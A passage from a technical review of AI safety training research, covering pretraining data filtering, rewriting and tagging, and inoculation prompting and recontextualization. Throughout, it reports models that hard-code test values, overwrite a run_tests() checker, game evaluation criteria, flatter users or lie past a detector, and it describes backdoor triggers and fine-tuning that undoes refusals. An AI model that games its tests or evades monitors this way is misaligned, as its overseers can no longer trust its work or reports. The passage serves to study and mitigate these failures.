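Song and colleagues then trained a model with DPO on different versions of the data and measured how often it favoured the response that people had chosen in the test set. Accuracy was 68.45% with the original data, 68.76% after they deleted the confirmed errors, and 68.96% when they swapped the backwards labels and deleted only the pairs where both records were at fault. Swapping beat deletion by about 17 of 8,535 test pairs, but each method had only one training run, and the deletion run used a slightly different version of the training software.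 On 142 test pairs whose own labels appeared to be backwards, deletion did better by two pairs.

That doesn't show that either method is better. The treatment affected only about 2.4% of the training pairs, so any difference was likely to be small, and the test measures agreement with preference labels, not harmful behaviour. Swapping also can't supply a good answer when both responses are unsafe, as they were in many of the pairs Kumar and colleagues checked.

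## Removing, rewriting or tagging harmful text before pretraining

By the time a developer starts correcting a model's responses, the model has already learned from billions of tokens of web text, some of it hateful, criminal or dangerous. Web pages usually have no prompt and no right answer to substitute, so developers have slightly different options before pretraining. They can remove harmful text so that the model doesn't learn its contents, rewrite it to keep the facts while explaining the harm, or tag it so that the model learns from it but also learns to recognise it as harmful.

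Removing harmful text before pretraining has had different effects in different studies. Maini and colleagues found that a model pretrained on only the safest text complied with more harmful requests than one pretrained on everything. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that removing text about dangerous biology protected a model against later tampering better than the other safeguards tested.

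### Scoring and rewriting web pages

Maini and colleagues use all three treatments and choose among them with a safety score from 0 to 5, where higher is worse. A page that scores 0 is suitable for children. Mild swearing scores 1, and medical advice without a disclaimer scores 2. Stereotypes and moderate violence score 3, while slurs, extremist beliefs and detailed advice that could cause harm score 4. Threats, hate speech and instructions for illegal acts score 5.

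The researchers scored a sample of pages with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but needed something cheaper for the whole corpus. They used a 7-billion-parameter language model and a small classifier, and gave each page the higher of the two scores. This catches more harmful text but also raises more false alarms. Some of the small models they tried were much too sensitive. One gave a page of Christmas worksheets a 3 for "illegal activity", and another gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses that jokingly described the sun as a ball of radiation.

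Llama-3.1-8B rewrites each page that scores 1 to 3, using a randomly chosen format such as a textbook chapter, a podcast or a chat between friends. Its instructions are to keep every idea, explain why sensitive ones are sensitive, and make each sentence safe even out of context. Early prompts for a summary lost too much detail. Prompts for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked better.

The original caption of the Duluth postcard describes two of the victims still hanging and the third on the ground. The website's invitation to post a comment immediately follows. In the rewritten conversation, the parent connects the lynchings to racism and says that they hurt people who deserved to be treated as equals.

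The rewrite adds a moral judgement that the caption lacks, but it can also lose facts. The opening of the conversation, which is all the paper prints, doesn't mention Duluth or 1920. The benchmark results may reflect the same problem. Adding rewrites to the safest text raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 42.7% to 43.5%, but the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 34.6% to 33.0%, a drop small enough that it could be noise.

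A model turns each page that scores 4 or 5 into a dialogue where a user asks for something harmful from the page and an assistant politely refuses, explains why, and offers an alternative where there is one. Llama then turns these dialogues into articles about ethics, which Maini and colleagues call moral education. A page of hacking instructions would reach the model being trained as a refused request and as an article about why hacking is wrong. This is closer to deletion than to how the postcard was treated, because the instructions should disappear.

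### Tagging

Tagging harmful text goes back to conditional pretraining, which Korbak and colleagues introduced in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They scored each stretch of text, put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it, and pretrained a model on all of it. To use the model, the developer starts its text with the "good" marker. Models of around 100 million parameters trained this way produced less toxic text than models fine-tuned after ordinary pretraining.

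If $p(y)$ is the probability of a text $y$ in the original data, a model that learned the markers perfectly would generate text with probability

$$p(y\mid\text{good})=\frac{p(y)\,P(\text{good}\mid y)}{P(\text{good})}$$

This is the reweighting formula for selection again, with $P(\text{good}\mid y)$ as the acceptance probability. In theory, a tagged model given the "good" marker writes the same text as a model trained on filtered data, but it has also learned to write the bad text. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) object to conditional pretraining for this reason in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, since a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training) might bring out the harmful knowledge.

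Maini and colleagues tag only the unsafe text. They insert a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content" at a random 5% of positions in the sequence, which worked better than 3% or 10%. The model learns to predict the token in harmful passages, and the developer can use that prediction as a warning.

Their decoding method, Safe Beam Search, keeps several partial responses going at once. At each step, it extends them with likely next tokens and calculates how probable the tag would be after each extension. If $\tau$ is the tag, $x$ the prompt and $y'$ an extended response, this probability is

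$$p_\tau(y')=\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x,y')$$

The method discards the half of the candidates with the highest values and keeps the most likely of the rest. Because the cut is relative, the method discards half the candidates even when all are harmless and, like best-of-n, keeps some even when all are harmful.

### What each treatment adds

To compare the treatments, Maini and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different data mixtures, then fine-tuned them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After this, all the models had an attack success rate (ASR) near zero, meaning they complied with almost none of the harmful requests in the test set. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on grade-school mathematics problems. Harmless training like this often weakens refusals, so the ASR afterwards measures how well the safety training lasts.

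| Pretraining data | ASR after harmless fine-tuning | Change from the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | – |
| Only text that scores 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| The same, plus rewrites of scores 1–3 | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| The same, plus tags | about 8% | about −12 |

The paper credits moral education with the largest gain, but adding it lowered the attack success rate by less than adding the rewrites or the refusals did. The mixture with moral education still had the lowest rate of any mixture without tags. Moral education was added last, when there was less left to improve, so it might have lowered the rate more on its own.

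The last row is the hardest to interpret. The paper's discussion of the 8% figure doesn't specify whether the model also used Safe Beam Search, so tagging during pretraining may not fully explain the result. A model trained with the tag only during instruction tuning had an ASR of about 30%, but it had "standard pretraining", which may mean it also lacked the rewrites, refusals and moral education.

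The models had the same size, training setup and instruction data, except that instruction tuning for the tagged models also included some tagged responses. The ablation does not give a token count for each mixture, so the models may have differed in how much distinct text they were trained on or how often it was repeated. There also seems to have been only one pretraining run per mixture, which makes the five-point rise from filtering less certain.

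The lack of a control for who wrote the new text is a more interesting gap. The rewrites came from Llama-3.1-8B, which had already had safety training. As with Epifano's model-written answers about bicycles, the rewrites might help partly because they sound like a careful assistant. Having Llama rewrite the same amount of harmless text would test this.

The filter in the second row was also drastic, removing anything that scored above 0, including pages with mild swearing or a passing mention of religion. Its failure is a good argument against pretraining only on text suitable for children, but it doesn't show that removing the worst pages would backfire.

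Refusing harmful requests more reliably is less useful if the model also refuses harmless ones. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, although their paper's introduction mentions a modest increase.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues had the narrower aim of releasing a model's weights without releasing knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Training such a model to refuse gives little protection, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away.

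The filter has two stages. The first lets through any document that contains fewer than two of 6,178 technical terms, and more than 90% of the corpus passes this test. A classifier checks the rest. Because most documents skip the classifier, the filter took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version drops the classifier and deletes everything the word list flags, about 8% of pretraining documents and 9% of those in a shorter final training stage. On labelled test documents, the list caught 98% of the dangerous ones, but only about half of the documents it flagged were dangerous.

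The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models trained on some text more than once to reach that total. The main test was a set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so the researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the two filtered models scored 34.7% and 33.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering barely changed the models' general knowledge.

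The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the biology they had missed, for up to 10,000 steps, but the models still had less knowledge of it than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps, since knowledge that a model has suppressed is much easier to recover than knowledge it never had. One of these safeguards, circuit breaking, changes a trained model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activations. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

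Still, 10,000 steps isn't a lot. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more for little extra money. Collecting the right text may be harder. The documents and tests they used, which also cover other fields, cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are a fairly harmless stand-in for really dangerous material.

Removal also doesn't help if someone gives the model the missing information. When the researchers put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking made getting such answers harder and worked well alongside filtering, but no combination of the two held up when the model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract with the questions.

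Rewriting was much less useful for this purpose. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers with false technical details, then mixed the results into the last stage of pretraining. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology tests. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit cues in the questions.

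Chen and colleagues tried removal at Anthropic, with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They report that it reduced harmful capabilities by 33%, but that figure needs unpacking. Accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and guessing would score 25%, so the reduction is

$$1-\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25}\approx 33\%$$

That reduction is 2.9 percentage points, or a third of a small advantage over guessing. By the same measure, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage, although the models and questions differed. Chen and colleagues kept the number of training examples equal and found no significant loss on harmless tests, so the effect is probably real, though modest.

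Their best classifier on artificial test documents was a large model given a written description of what counts as harmful. But when the researchers used it to check what a smaller classifier had flagged, the combined filter slightly increased accuracy on the harmful questions instead of lowering it, probably because real web pages differed too much from the artificial ones. A developer should test a filter on the kind of text it will process, and preferably also by training a model on the filtered data.

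### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter keeps or removes a whole page, even if the page is about growing vegetables and mentions salmonella only once. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the unwanted words and phrases. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

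They tested two versions of the method. Loss masking lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model can't read them either. A small classifier picks out the tokens using the words on both sides, because a word like "virus" might refer to a disease or a computer program.

Rathi and Radford measure the effect by how much computing power the filter wastes. Let $C$ be the computing power used to train the filtered model, $L$ its loss on medical text, and $C_0(L)$ the computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is

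$$s=\frac{C}{C_0(L)}$$

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the token-filtered one with less than a seven-thousandth of the training. The token-filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology, but just as well in subjects further from medicine.

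The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging for using the method on larger models. But 1.8 billion parameters is still small, and a high loss on medical text doesn't rule out that a more capable model could work out the missing facts.

### Knowledge and behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile their success with the result from Maini and colleagues. Altering a virus takes precise information that appears in relatively few documents, so removing those documents can keep the model from learning it. Being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model can pick up the tendency from all sorts of text. The hacked `Extract` takes no special knowledge either. Anyone who can write a Python function can write one that returns `[1, 3]`, so a filter would have to remove Python from the data to remove the ability.

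They tested this idea on two of the 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one pretrained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Fine-tuning on harmful examples broke the filtered model's refusals almost as easily as the unfiltered model's. The filtered model was also much more vulnerable to prompts that contained several examples of an assistant complying.

This supports the distinction only weakly. Compared with the biology experiment, the models were smaller, the filter was broader, and the test measured compliance instead of factual knowledge. A better experiment would remove each kind of text from the same corpus and measure both knowledge and compliance after each removal.

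The distinction also matters for Chen and colleagues' proposal to remove research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive people or sabotage their work. Removing them might keep a model from learning the details of a particular monitoring scheme, but it would probably do less to reduce the model's willingness to deceive, which doesn't depend on having read those papers.

Maini and colleagues argue that a model needs to see harmful material to learn how to respond to it. Rathi and Radford's work on token filtering provides a good test of this claim. They fine-tuned their filtered models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. If exposure were always necessary, the models with the least medical knowledge should have had the most trouble.

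Models trained with token removal instead refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. Models trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford think the task was easy after token removal because the model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That could also explain the weaker results with the other methods. Loss masking leaves medical words visible, and document filtering leaves them scattered through pages mostly about other subjects, so medicine is less clearly unfamiliar to the model. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

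Unfamiliarity is a useful signal only when the developer wants the model to refuse a whole subject. The filtered models were worse at distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease, so they would probably struggle to answer questions about one while refusing questions about the other. Many harmful requests also use ordinary words, and a model needs to understand both "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill my neighbour?" to treat them differently.

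A model can learn to refuse every question about a subject it knows almost nothing about, but it probably needs some exposure to the subject to tell acceptable requests from unacceptable ones. The claim that models need exposure is therefore too broad. Refusal training is still worthwhile for a model that lacks knowledge of a subject, because the model can still give false answers. For example, one of the filtered models told a user that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

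### How much text has to go

Removing dangerous knowledge is difficult because it overlaps with useful knowledge. An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse has said publicly that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a fairly small effect on what the company's models could do in those areas. Broader filtering had mixed results. Making the models truly unhelpful for weapons work would probably have meant removing so much chemistry and biology that they would become much less useful to scientists. Anthropic chose instead to rely on classifiers that detect dangerous requests and answers while the model is in use.

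That statement came without numbers or details of the filters, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the modest effect Chen and colleagues measured. It also suggests why the other two experiments did better, since both removed much more than the most dangerous text. Rathi and Radford removed most of medicine, and O'Brien and colleagues deleted many harmless documents to avoid missing dangerous ones. The experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure that broader filtering caused the better results, but developers have little reason to expect a narrow filter to reproduce them.

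A more capable model may also need less of the dangerous text, because it could combine general science with scattered hints or search the web for what it doesn't know. None of these experiments tests whether a frontier model could reconstruct the missing knowledge by reasoning, but the tests with the abstracts show that even a 6.9-billion-parameter model can use dangerous information when someone supplies it.

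This makes filtering more attractive for models with public weights than for models that run only on a company's servers. A company can monitor its own model, and will have to if the model can search the web. Nobody can monitor every downloaded copy of a public model, so it matters more that the missing knowledge is hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could still filter the training data for a model on its own servers, keep the sensitive material in a separate database, and give the model access to it only when working for trusted users.

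## Changing the prompt instead of the answer

Filtering misses some bad examples, and correcting bad examples requires good answers, which may not exist for a hard software problem. Prompt reframing avoids these problems by keeping the response and replacing the prompt with one that makes the response reasonable.

### Two procedures

Inoculation prompting starts from a fixed dataset, so the responses already exist and nobody generates new ones:

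1. Take a set of rows whose responses show an unwanted behaviour.
2. Write an instruction $s$ that asks for this behaviour.
3. Training context: add $s$ to the prompts and fine-tune on the original responses.
4. In use: leave $s$ out.

Recontextualization uses responses that the model writes during training, so it has two contexts to set:

1. Generation context: add an instruction that discourages the misbehaviour, and sample responses from the current model.
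2. Score the responses with the usual reward, flaws included.
3. Training context: swap the discouraging instruction for one that permits the misbehaviour, and update the model as if it had written its responses to that prompt.
4. Repeat from step 1. In use, give the model ordinary prompts.

The second procedure can omit either instruction, as long as the training prompt is more permissive than the generation prompt. An older method called context distillation, for example, adds an instruction for generation and deletes it for training.

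With the `Extract` exercise, the generation prompt would tell the model never to hard-code a test value. Most of the responses would then be honest, though a few hacks would slip through and pass the visible test. The training prompt would say that passing the test is all that matters. Under that prompt, an honest response teaches the model to write a general solution even when it has permission to cheat, while a hack only teaches it to cheat when it has permission. (Swapping the prompts in the other direction makes hacking worse.)

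### Explaining away

Suppose a hacked answer has probability 0.01 under the ordinary prompt and 0.5 under a prompt that asks for a hack. The loss on the row is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 4.6 nats with the ordinary prompt and 0.7 with the inoculating one. If $C_0$ is the ordinary context and $C_s$ the context with the instruction added, the instruction accounts for

$$\log \pi(y\mid x,C_s)-\log \pi(y\mid x,C_0)$$

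or 3.9 nats in this case. Statisticians call this explaining away: once one cause accounts for an observation, the observation is weaker evidence for any other cause. The instruction accounts for most of the hack, so the model can fit the row without becoming a model that hacks in general.

The inoculating prompt reduces how much the model learns from the answer but doesn't eliminate it. To raise the answer's probability to 0.9, training has to increase its log-odds by 6.8 under the ordinary prompt and by 2.2 under the inoculating one, about a third as much.

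Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, derive a similar result for training that maximises a reward while penalising divergence from the original model $\pi_0$. They treat the reward as a sum of scores for separate concepts, such as helpfulness or formality. If $c_i$ is a classifier's score for concept $i$ and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best possible model satisfies

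$$\log \pi^\star(y\mid x)=\log \pi_0(y\mid x)+\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y)+K(x)$$

where $K(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An instruction that already raises the log probability of responses with an unwanted concept supplies that concept's term in the sum, and training only has to supply the others.

On this account, inoculation should have much the same effect as other ways of removing the term, and in one test it did. Bhalla and colleagues poisoned 5% of the prompts in Olmo 3's fine-tuning and preference data with a trait such as overconfidence or conflict avoidance, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the result. Three methods reduced the traits substantially: inoculation, steering the model's internal activations, and subtracting a concept score from the reward. Filtering out the tokens that expressed a trait was less reliable when the trait was spread thinly through the text.

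### How much carries over

The formula only describes what is left to learn under the training prompt. What matters to a developer is how much of it carries over to ordinary prompts, and Wichers and colleagues offer a simple model of that. Let $T$ be the level of some trait, such as the share of solutions that are hacks, and let $T^\star$ be its level in the training data. If training continues until the model matches the data, then

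$$T_{\text{after}}(C_0)-T_{\text{before}}(C_0)=k\,\bigl(T^\star-T_{\text{before}}(C_s)\bigr)$$

Here $k$ is the fraction of the change under the training prompt that also appears under ordinary prompts. Suppose a model hacks 5% of the time under ordinary prompts and 80% of the time when asked to, and every row in the data is a hack. Without inoculation, training would raise the hacking rate under ordinary prompts to 100%. With inoculation, training would raise the rate under the training prompt by 20 points, from 80% to 100%. The rate under ordinary prompts would then rise by 20 points to 25% if $k=1$, or by 10 points to 15% if $k=0.5$.

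A small $k$ also reduces how much of a useful skill carries over. If the model initially writes valid code 40% of the time under either prompt, and 90% of the training examples contain valid code, training brings it to 90% when $k=1$ but only 65% when $k=0.5$. The ideal instruction therefore brings out the bad trait, doesn't affect the good one, and is plain enough that what the model learns under it carries over.

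Wichers and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1 mini with about 1,700 training prompts and responses that combined two traits. When the responses were playful and brief and the instruction during training was to be brief, the model learned almost no brevity, but almost as much playfulness as it did without inoculation. When the responses were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness stopped the model from learning either trait. Playful responses tend to be warm, so the instruction also accounted for much of the empathy. Across 32 measurements, $k$ was close to 1, but rather lower where the effect was large.

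### Learning one trait and not the other

Tan and colleagues give the clearest demonstration of this selectivity. They rewrote the answers to grade-school mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model then answered unrelated questions in capitalised Spanish. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, the model answered in English, often still in capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals. The Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1's use of capitals less consistent, and nobody has worked out why. A smaller Qwen model didn't have this problem.

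Inoculation also works when applied to only part of a dataset. After training on a dataset with half its answers in Spanish and half in French, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added the instruction to only the Spanish rows, the model reliably answered in French. This version requires someone to label the rows.

If explaining away is the right account, an instruction should work only when the model already connects it with the behaviour. Tan and colleagues tested this by first training a Qwen model to write in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on Spanish text in capitals with one of the two prompts. "You are Bob" protected against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, so the evidence is good but uneven.

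Emergent misalignment is the more practical case. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it when the training data contained insecure code, reward hacking or even harmless rows about odd tastes in art and music. The last result suggests that an instruction can work without describing the rows accurately, as long as it describes what the model would otherwise generalise from them. Tan and colleagues guess that the model treats the odd tastes as evidence of ill will, which the instruction already explains.

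However, the inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, which had only stopped the behaviour from spreading to other subjects. A developer with rows like `Extract` wants to get rid of both the hack and its spread, and so needs an instruction aimed at the hack. Even the protection against EM is incomplete, since Dubiński and colleagues found that misaligned answers came back under several other system prompts.

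The instruction has to mention the relevant flaw. For the insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors worked, but a nearly identical one that mentioned writing code without mentioning the errors did not. This is evidence against the idea that any fixed prompt would have the same effect.

An experiment on backdoors, hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour, illustrates the same point. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 insecure coding rows that contained a trigger with 6,000 secure rows that didn't. A prompt saying that the assistant was malicious only when it saw an unusual token made the trigger largely ineffective, even though the prompt didn't name the token or mark the poisoned rows. A prompt that called the assistant malicious without this condition was much less effective, presumably because it was true of only half the data.

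### Keeping the skill

None of this shows whether an inoculated model still learns what the data is meant to teach. Wichers and colleagues designed their experiments around that question, with four datasets that each combine a useful skill with a fault:

| Task and model | Fault in the training data | Result with inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Python exercises, Qwen 2 7B | Returning the value the test checks for | Less hacking, and with two of four instructions better results than before training |
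| Scoring restaurant reviews, Llama 3 8B | Reviews that mention ambiance always get high scores | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Greatest common divisors, Gemma 2B | The response always agrees with the user | Less agreement with wrong answers, usually with a small loss of accuracy |
| Replies to opinions on Reddit, Qwen 2 7B | Persuasive replies that are also abusive | Four of five instructions reduced harassment |

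The coding result is the most surprising because every training row was a hack. The model probably improved by learning Python syntax and how to follow the prompt, which it could learn as well from a hacked function as from a correct one. In the Reddit experiment, persuasiveness also rose slightly, but the language model that judged it may have rated arguments higher for being polite.

In all four settings, the researchers compared inoculation with the simpler approach of training on unchanged prompts and adding a warning, such as a request for a general solution, only when the model was used. The warning helped less than inoculation. Instructions unrelated to the fault, such as a request to avoid C#, also did much worse than real inoculation.

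Small changes of wording could still spoil the effect. In the sycophancy experiment, telling the model to *behave* as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to *respond* as if it was. When the instruction asked for lavish praise, the trained model praised users less but still agreed with their mistakes. The instruction had inoculated the model only against the behaviour it described, which was not the one the developer wanted to prevent.

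### Choosing the instruction

If the simple model is right, the developer can avoid that mistake without a training run for every candidate, by trying each instruction on the model before training and choosing the one that brings out the most bad behaviour. Wichers and colleagues measured how well this predicts success, using a correlation where 1 would mean perfect prediction. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies, and 0.57 for both sycophancy and a version of the coding task that used Mixtral, a model already trained to follow instructions.

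This is good enough to discard the worst candidates. In the sycophancy experiment, every instruction that failed to make the untrained model more sycophantic also failed as an inoculation. But three instructions that made it very sycophantic also protected it poorly.

With Qwen 2 on the coding task, the method could not distinguish between instructions, because none made the untrained model hack. Inoculation still worked, which is a problem for the explanation. Sampling may be too crude a test. If an instruction raises the probability of a hack from one in a million to one in a thousand, the hack's log probability rises by 6.9 nats, yet a few hundred samples may contain no hacks. Wichers and colleagues point out that this Qwen model had no instruction training, so it may also have started to obey the instruction only partway through fine-tuning. Measuring log probabilities directly would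 help to settle this.

Preliminary results on the coding and Reddit tasks also suggest that inoculation's protection fades as training goes on, perhaps because training gradually changes how the model interprets the instruction. In two of the six models tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave on request. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, hacked more when asked to and complied with more harmful requests of other kinds. A company that lets the public write prompts would have to train that willingness out.

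### When the model writes its own responses

Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of bad rows to inoculate, because the model keeps producing new ones and a flawed reward reinforces some of them. Azarbal and colleagues apply recontextualization to this problem in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) and report that it reduced four kinds of misbehaviour: gaming the evaluation criteria, special-casing incorrect tests, overwriting the function that checks the code, and sycophancy.

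In the experiment on evaluation criteria, users asked for a piece of writing and mentioned a crude measure of success, such as the presence of certain keywords. The researchers used best-of-n sampling, drawing 50 responses per prompt from GPT-4.1 mini and keeping the one that scored best on that measure. Fine-tuning the model on these responses made it game the measure more. When the training prompt told the model to overfit to the measure, however, the model gamed it less than before fine-tuning.

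The two prompts had to differ. Training under the same prompt that generated the responses increased gaming, whether that prompt encouraged gaming, discouraged it or didn't mention it. So telling the model to behave well throughout is not enough when cheating earns a higher reward, because the cheating responses are still selected and the model learns to give them despite the instruction.

In the experiment on special-cased tests, each Python exercise came with three tests, the first of which was wrong. A model could pass all three only by writing a special case for the wrong one. Ordinary training increased these hacks. The best remedy was to use a prompt that forbade hard-coding when generating answers, then one that allowed it when training on them.

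An earlier experiment with a lie detector is harder to interpret. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward that favoured lies unless a detector caught them, which it did 70% of the time. Recontextualization led to less deception and a higher true reward (the reward with all credit for lies removed). But the researchers later traced much of this to a quirk of the training algorithm. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, ignores responses whose probabilities have shifted too far. Changing the prompts pushed many responses past that limit, so the model changed less overall. Random prompts worked about as well, so this result doesn't show much about what the permissive prompt contributed. The researchers have since recommended a different calculation.

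With a detector that caught 95% of lies, recontextualization was a slight handicap:

| Training | Deceptive responses | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 1.90 |
| Recontextualized | 6.0% | 1.71 |

Both models were more honest than before training, when 11.2% of responses were deceptive. But the ordinary reward was already making the model more honest, and the permissive prompt weakened that effect. This is a drawback because developers rarely know how good a reward is, though it is much smaller than the damage a bad reward can do.

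### A harder test in reinforcement learning

*Steering RL Training* compares inoculation with several other remedies for reward hacking, and inoculation does less well there. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems. They told the model in each prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would check its solution, but not that it could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. The model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers before training, and hacked in about 79% after 200 steps of GRPO.

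One remedy was to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a monitor detected a hack. With a perfect monitor, this kept hacking at about 0%, while dropping the detected hacks from training left it at 0.9%. Both methods solved more problems honestly than a model trained without the loophole, a result the researchers hadn't expected and can't yet explain. The penalty also brought hacking down to 0% when the monitor was a probe that read the model's activations, even though the probe was right only 80% of the time during training.

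The researchers tried several system prompts for inoculation. One described passing the tests as the model's only objective, and another described the task as a search for weaknesses in the training environment. Some runs ended with little hacking under ordinary prompts, but in others the model learned the hack almost completely. Combining the first prompt with an exact description of the loophole gave the best protection, but it also did the most damage to the model's programming ability. This combination has little practical use, because a developer who can describe a loophole exactly can usually close it.

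A plausible reason for the difference is that a penalty removes the reward for hacking, so the model keeps practising honest solutions. Inoculation instead encourages the model to hack during training, and it did so in nearly all of those runs. Any protection then depends on the model hacking only when it sees the inoculation prompt, and the model gets less practice at real programming. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, and each setup had only three runs, which is few when the outcomes vary so much.

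Inoculation looks better in a 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking. According to *Steering RL Training*, Anthropic used it in production reinforcement learning with a large model and found that reward hacking led to less misalignment of other kinds. The study didn't examine how much the model learned to hack or whether its performance suffered. *Steering RL Training* measured both but not broader misalignment, so the two results don't conflict. They also fit what Tan and colleagues saw with insecure code, where the model still wrote insecure code but didn't become misaligned more broadly.

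Inoculation is therefore more convincing as a fallback than as a cure. If some hacks will get past the monitors whatever the developer does, inoculation is worth using to limit what else the model learns from them. The developer still needs the monitors to keep the model from learning to hack.

### Does this teach models to ignore instructions?

Real datasets are mostly good, so if a developer adds a request for hacked code to every prompt, many examples will pair that request with an honest solution. Training on them rewards the model for disobeying. Recontextualization deliberately adds such a request to every prompt anyway. In the lie-detector experiment, every training prompt told the model to lie, although only about a quarter of the responses were deceptive when training began.

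Wichers and colleagues discussed this problem with readers when they announced the work online. One reader observed that a bad instruction followed by a good response could teach the model three things: to behave well in general, to ignore bad instructions, or to ignore all instructions. The developer wants the first. The second would make later inoculation less effective, because a model that ignores the bad instruction would not attribute the bad response to it. The third would make the model less useful.

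The earlier simple model predicts the first effect. If the data contains no hacks, $T^\star$ is zero, and an instruction that brings out a lot of hacking makes the right-hand side negative. Training should then push hacking below its original level, which is how recontextualization can improve a model's behavior. But the same rows produce both the benefit and the danger, and nothing in a row determines which of the three lessons the model learns.

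The measured harm is small so far. On entirely clean data, inoculation caused no significant loss of performance in any of the four tasks. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions such as a word limit, inoculation on clean data made no difference after the coding task but lowered the score after the Reddit task. Azarbal and colleagues also ran IFEval in their sycophancy experiment, together with AlpacaEval, the general comparison of answers:

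| Prompt for generation → prompt for training | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.1 | 23.3 |
| Neutral → neutral | 57.6 | 31.8 |
| Discouraging → neutral | 55.5 | 31.9 |
| Discouraging → encouraging | 55.4 | 30.0 |
| Neutral → encouraging | 55.5 | 29.3 |

Ordinary training lowered the IFEval score by 2.5 points, and recontextualization lowered it by about two more. Switching from a discouraging prompt to a neutral one reduced the score about as much as the stronger versions did, even though it never involved asking the model for anything bad. The loss may therefore come from any mismatch between prompt and response, not specifically from disobeying bad instructions.

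A developer can reduce the mismatch by writing an instruction that is true of every row, as in the backdoor experiment. One reader suggested telling the model to get reward by any means, honest or not. But Wichers and colleagues had found that such general instructions worked less well than specific ones, probably because their models couldn't infer what the instruction meant for a given task. When Azarbal and colleagues studied evaluation criteria, however, a general request to overfit worked better than a description of the particular cheat. The tasks and models differed too much to say which result is typical.

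It is also unclear how much a mismatch matters. Tan and colleagues needed an instruction that fitted both halves of their backdoor data, but Wichers and colleagues used the same request for hacks throughout a half-honest coding dataset and did well with all three instructions they tried. Labelling the rows and inoculating only the bad ones would avoid the problem, but inoculation was supposed to make labelling unnecessary.

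In the same discussion, one co-author said they had started the project hoping that requesting the hack would turn it into obedience, so the model would never learn to defy its users. If so, one general instruction to pursue reward might protect a model throughout training. The co-author now thinks inoculation probably doesn't work this way, and that it works mainly by making the model behave at least as badly as the data, so training doesn't push it to cheat more. This explanation fits the results on clean data better, but it makes one general instruction less likely to be enough.

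### Describing the judge

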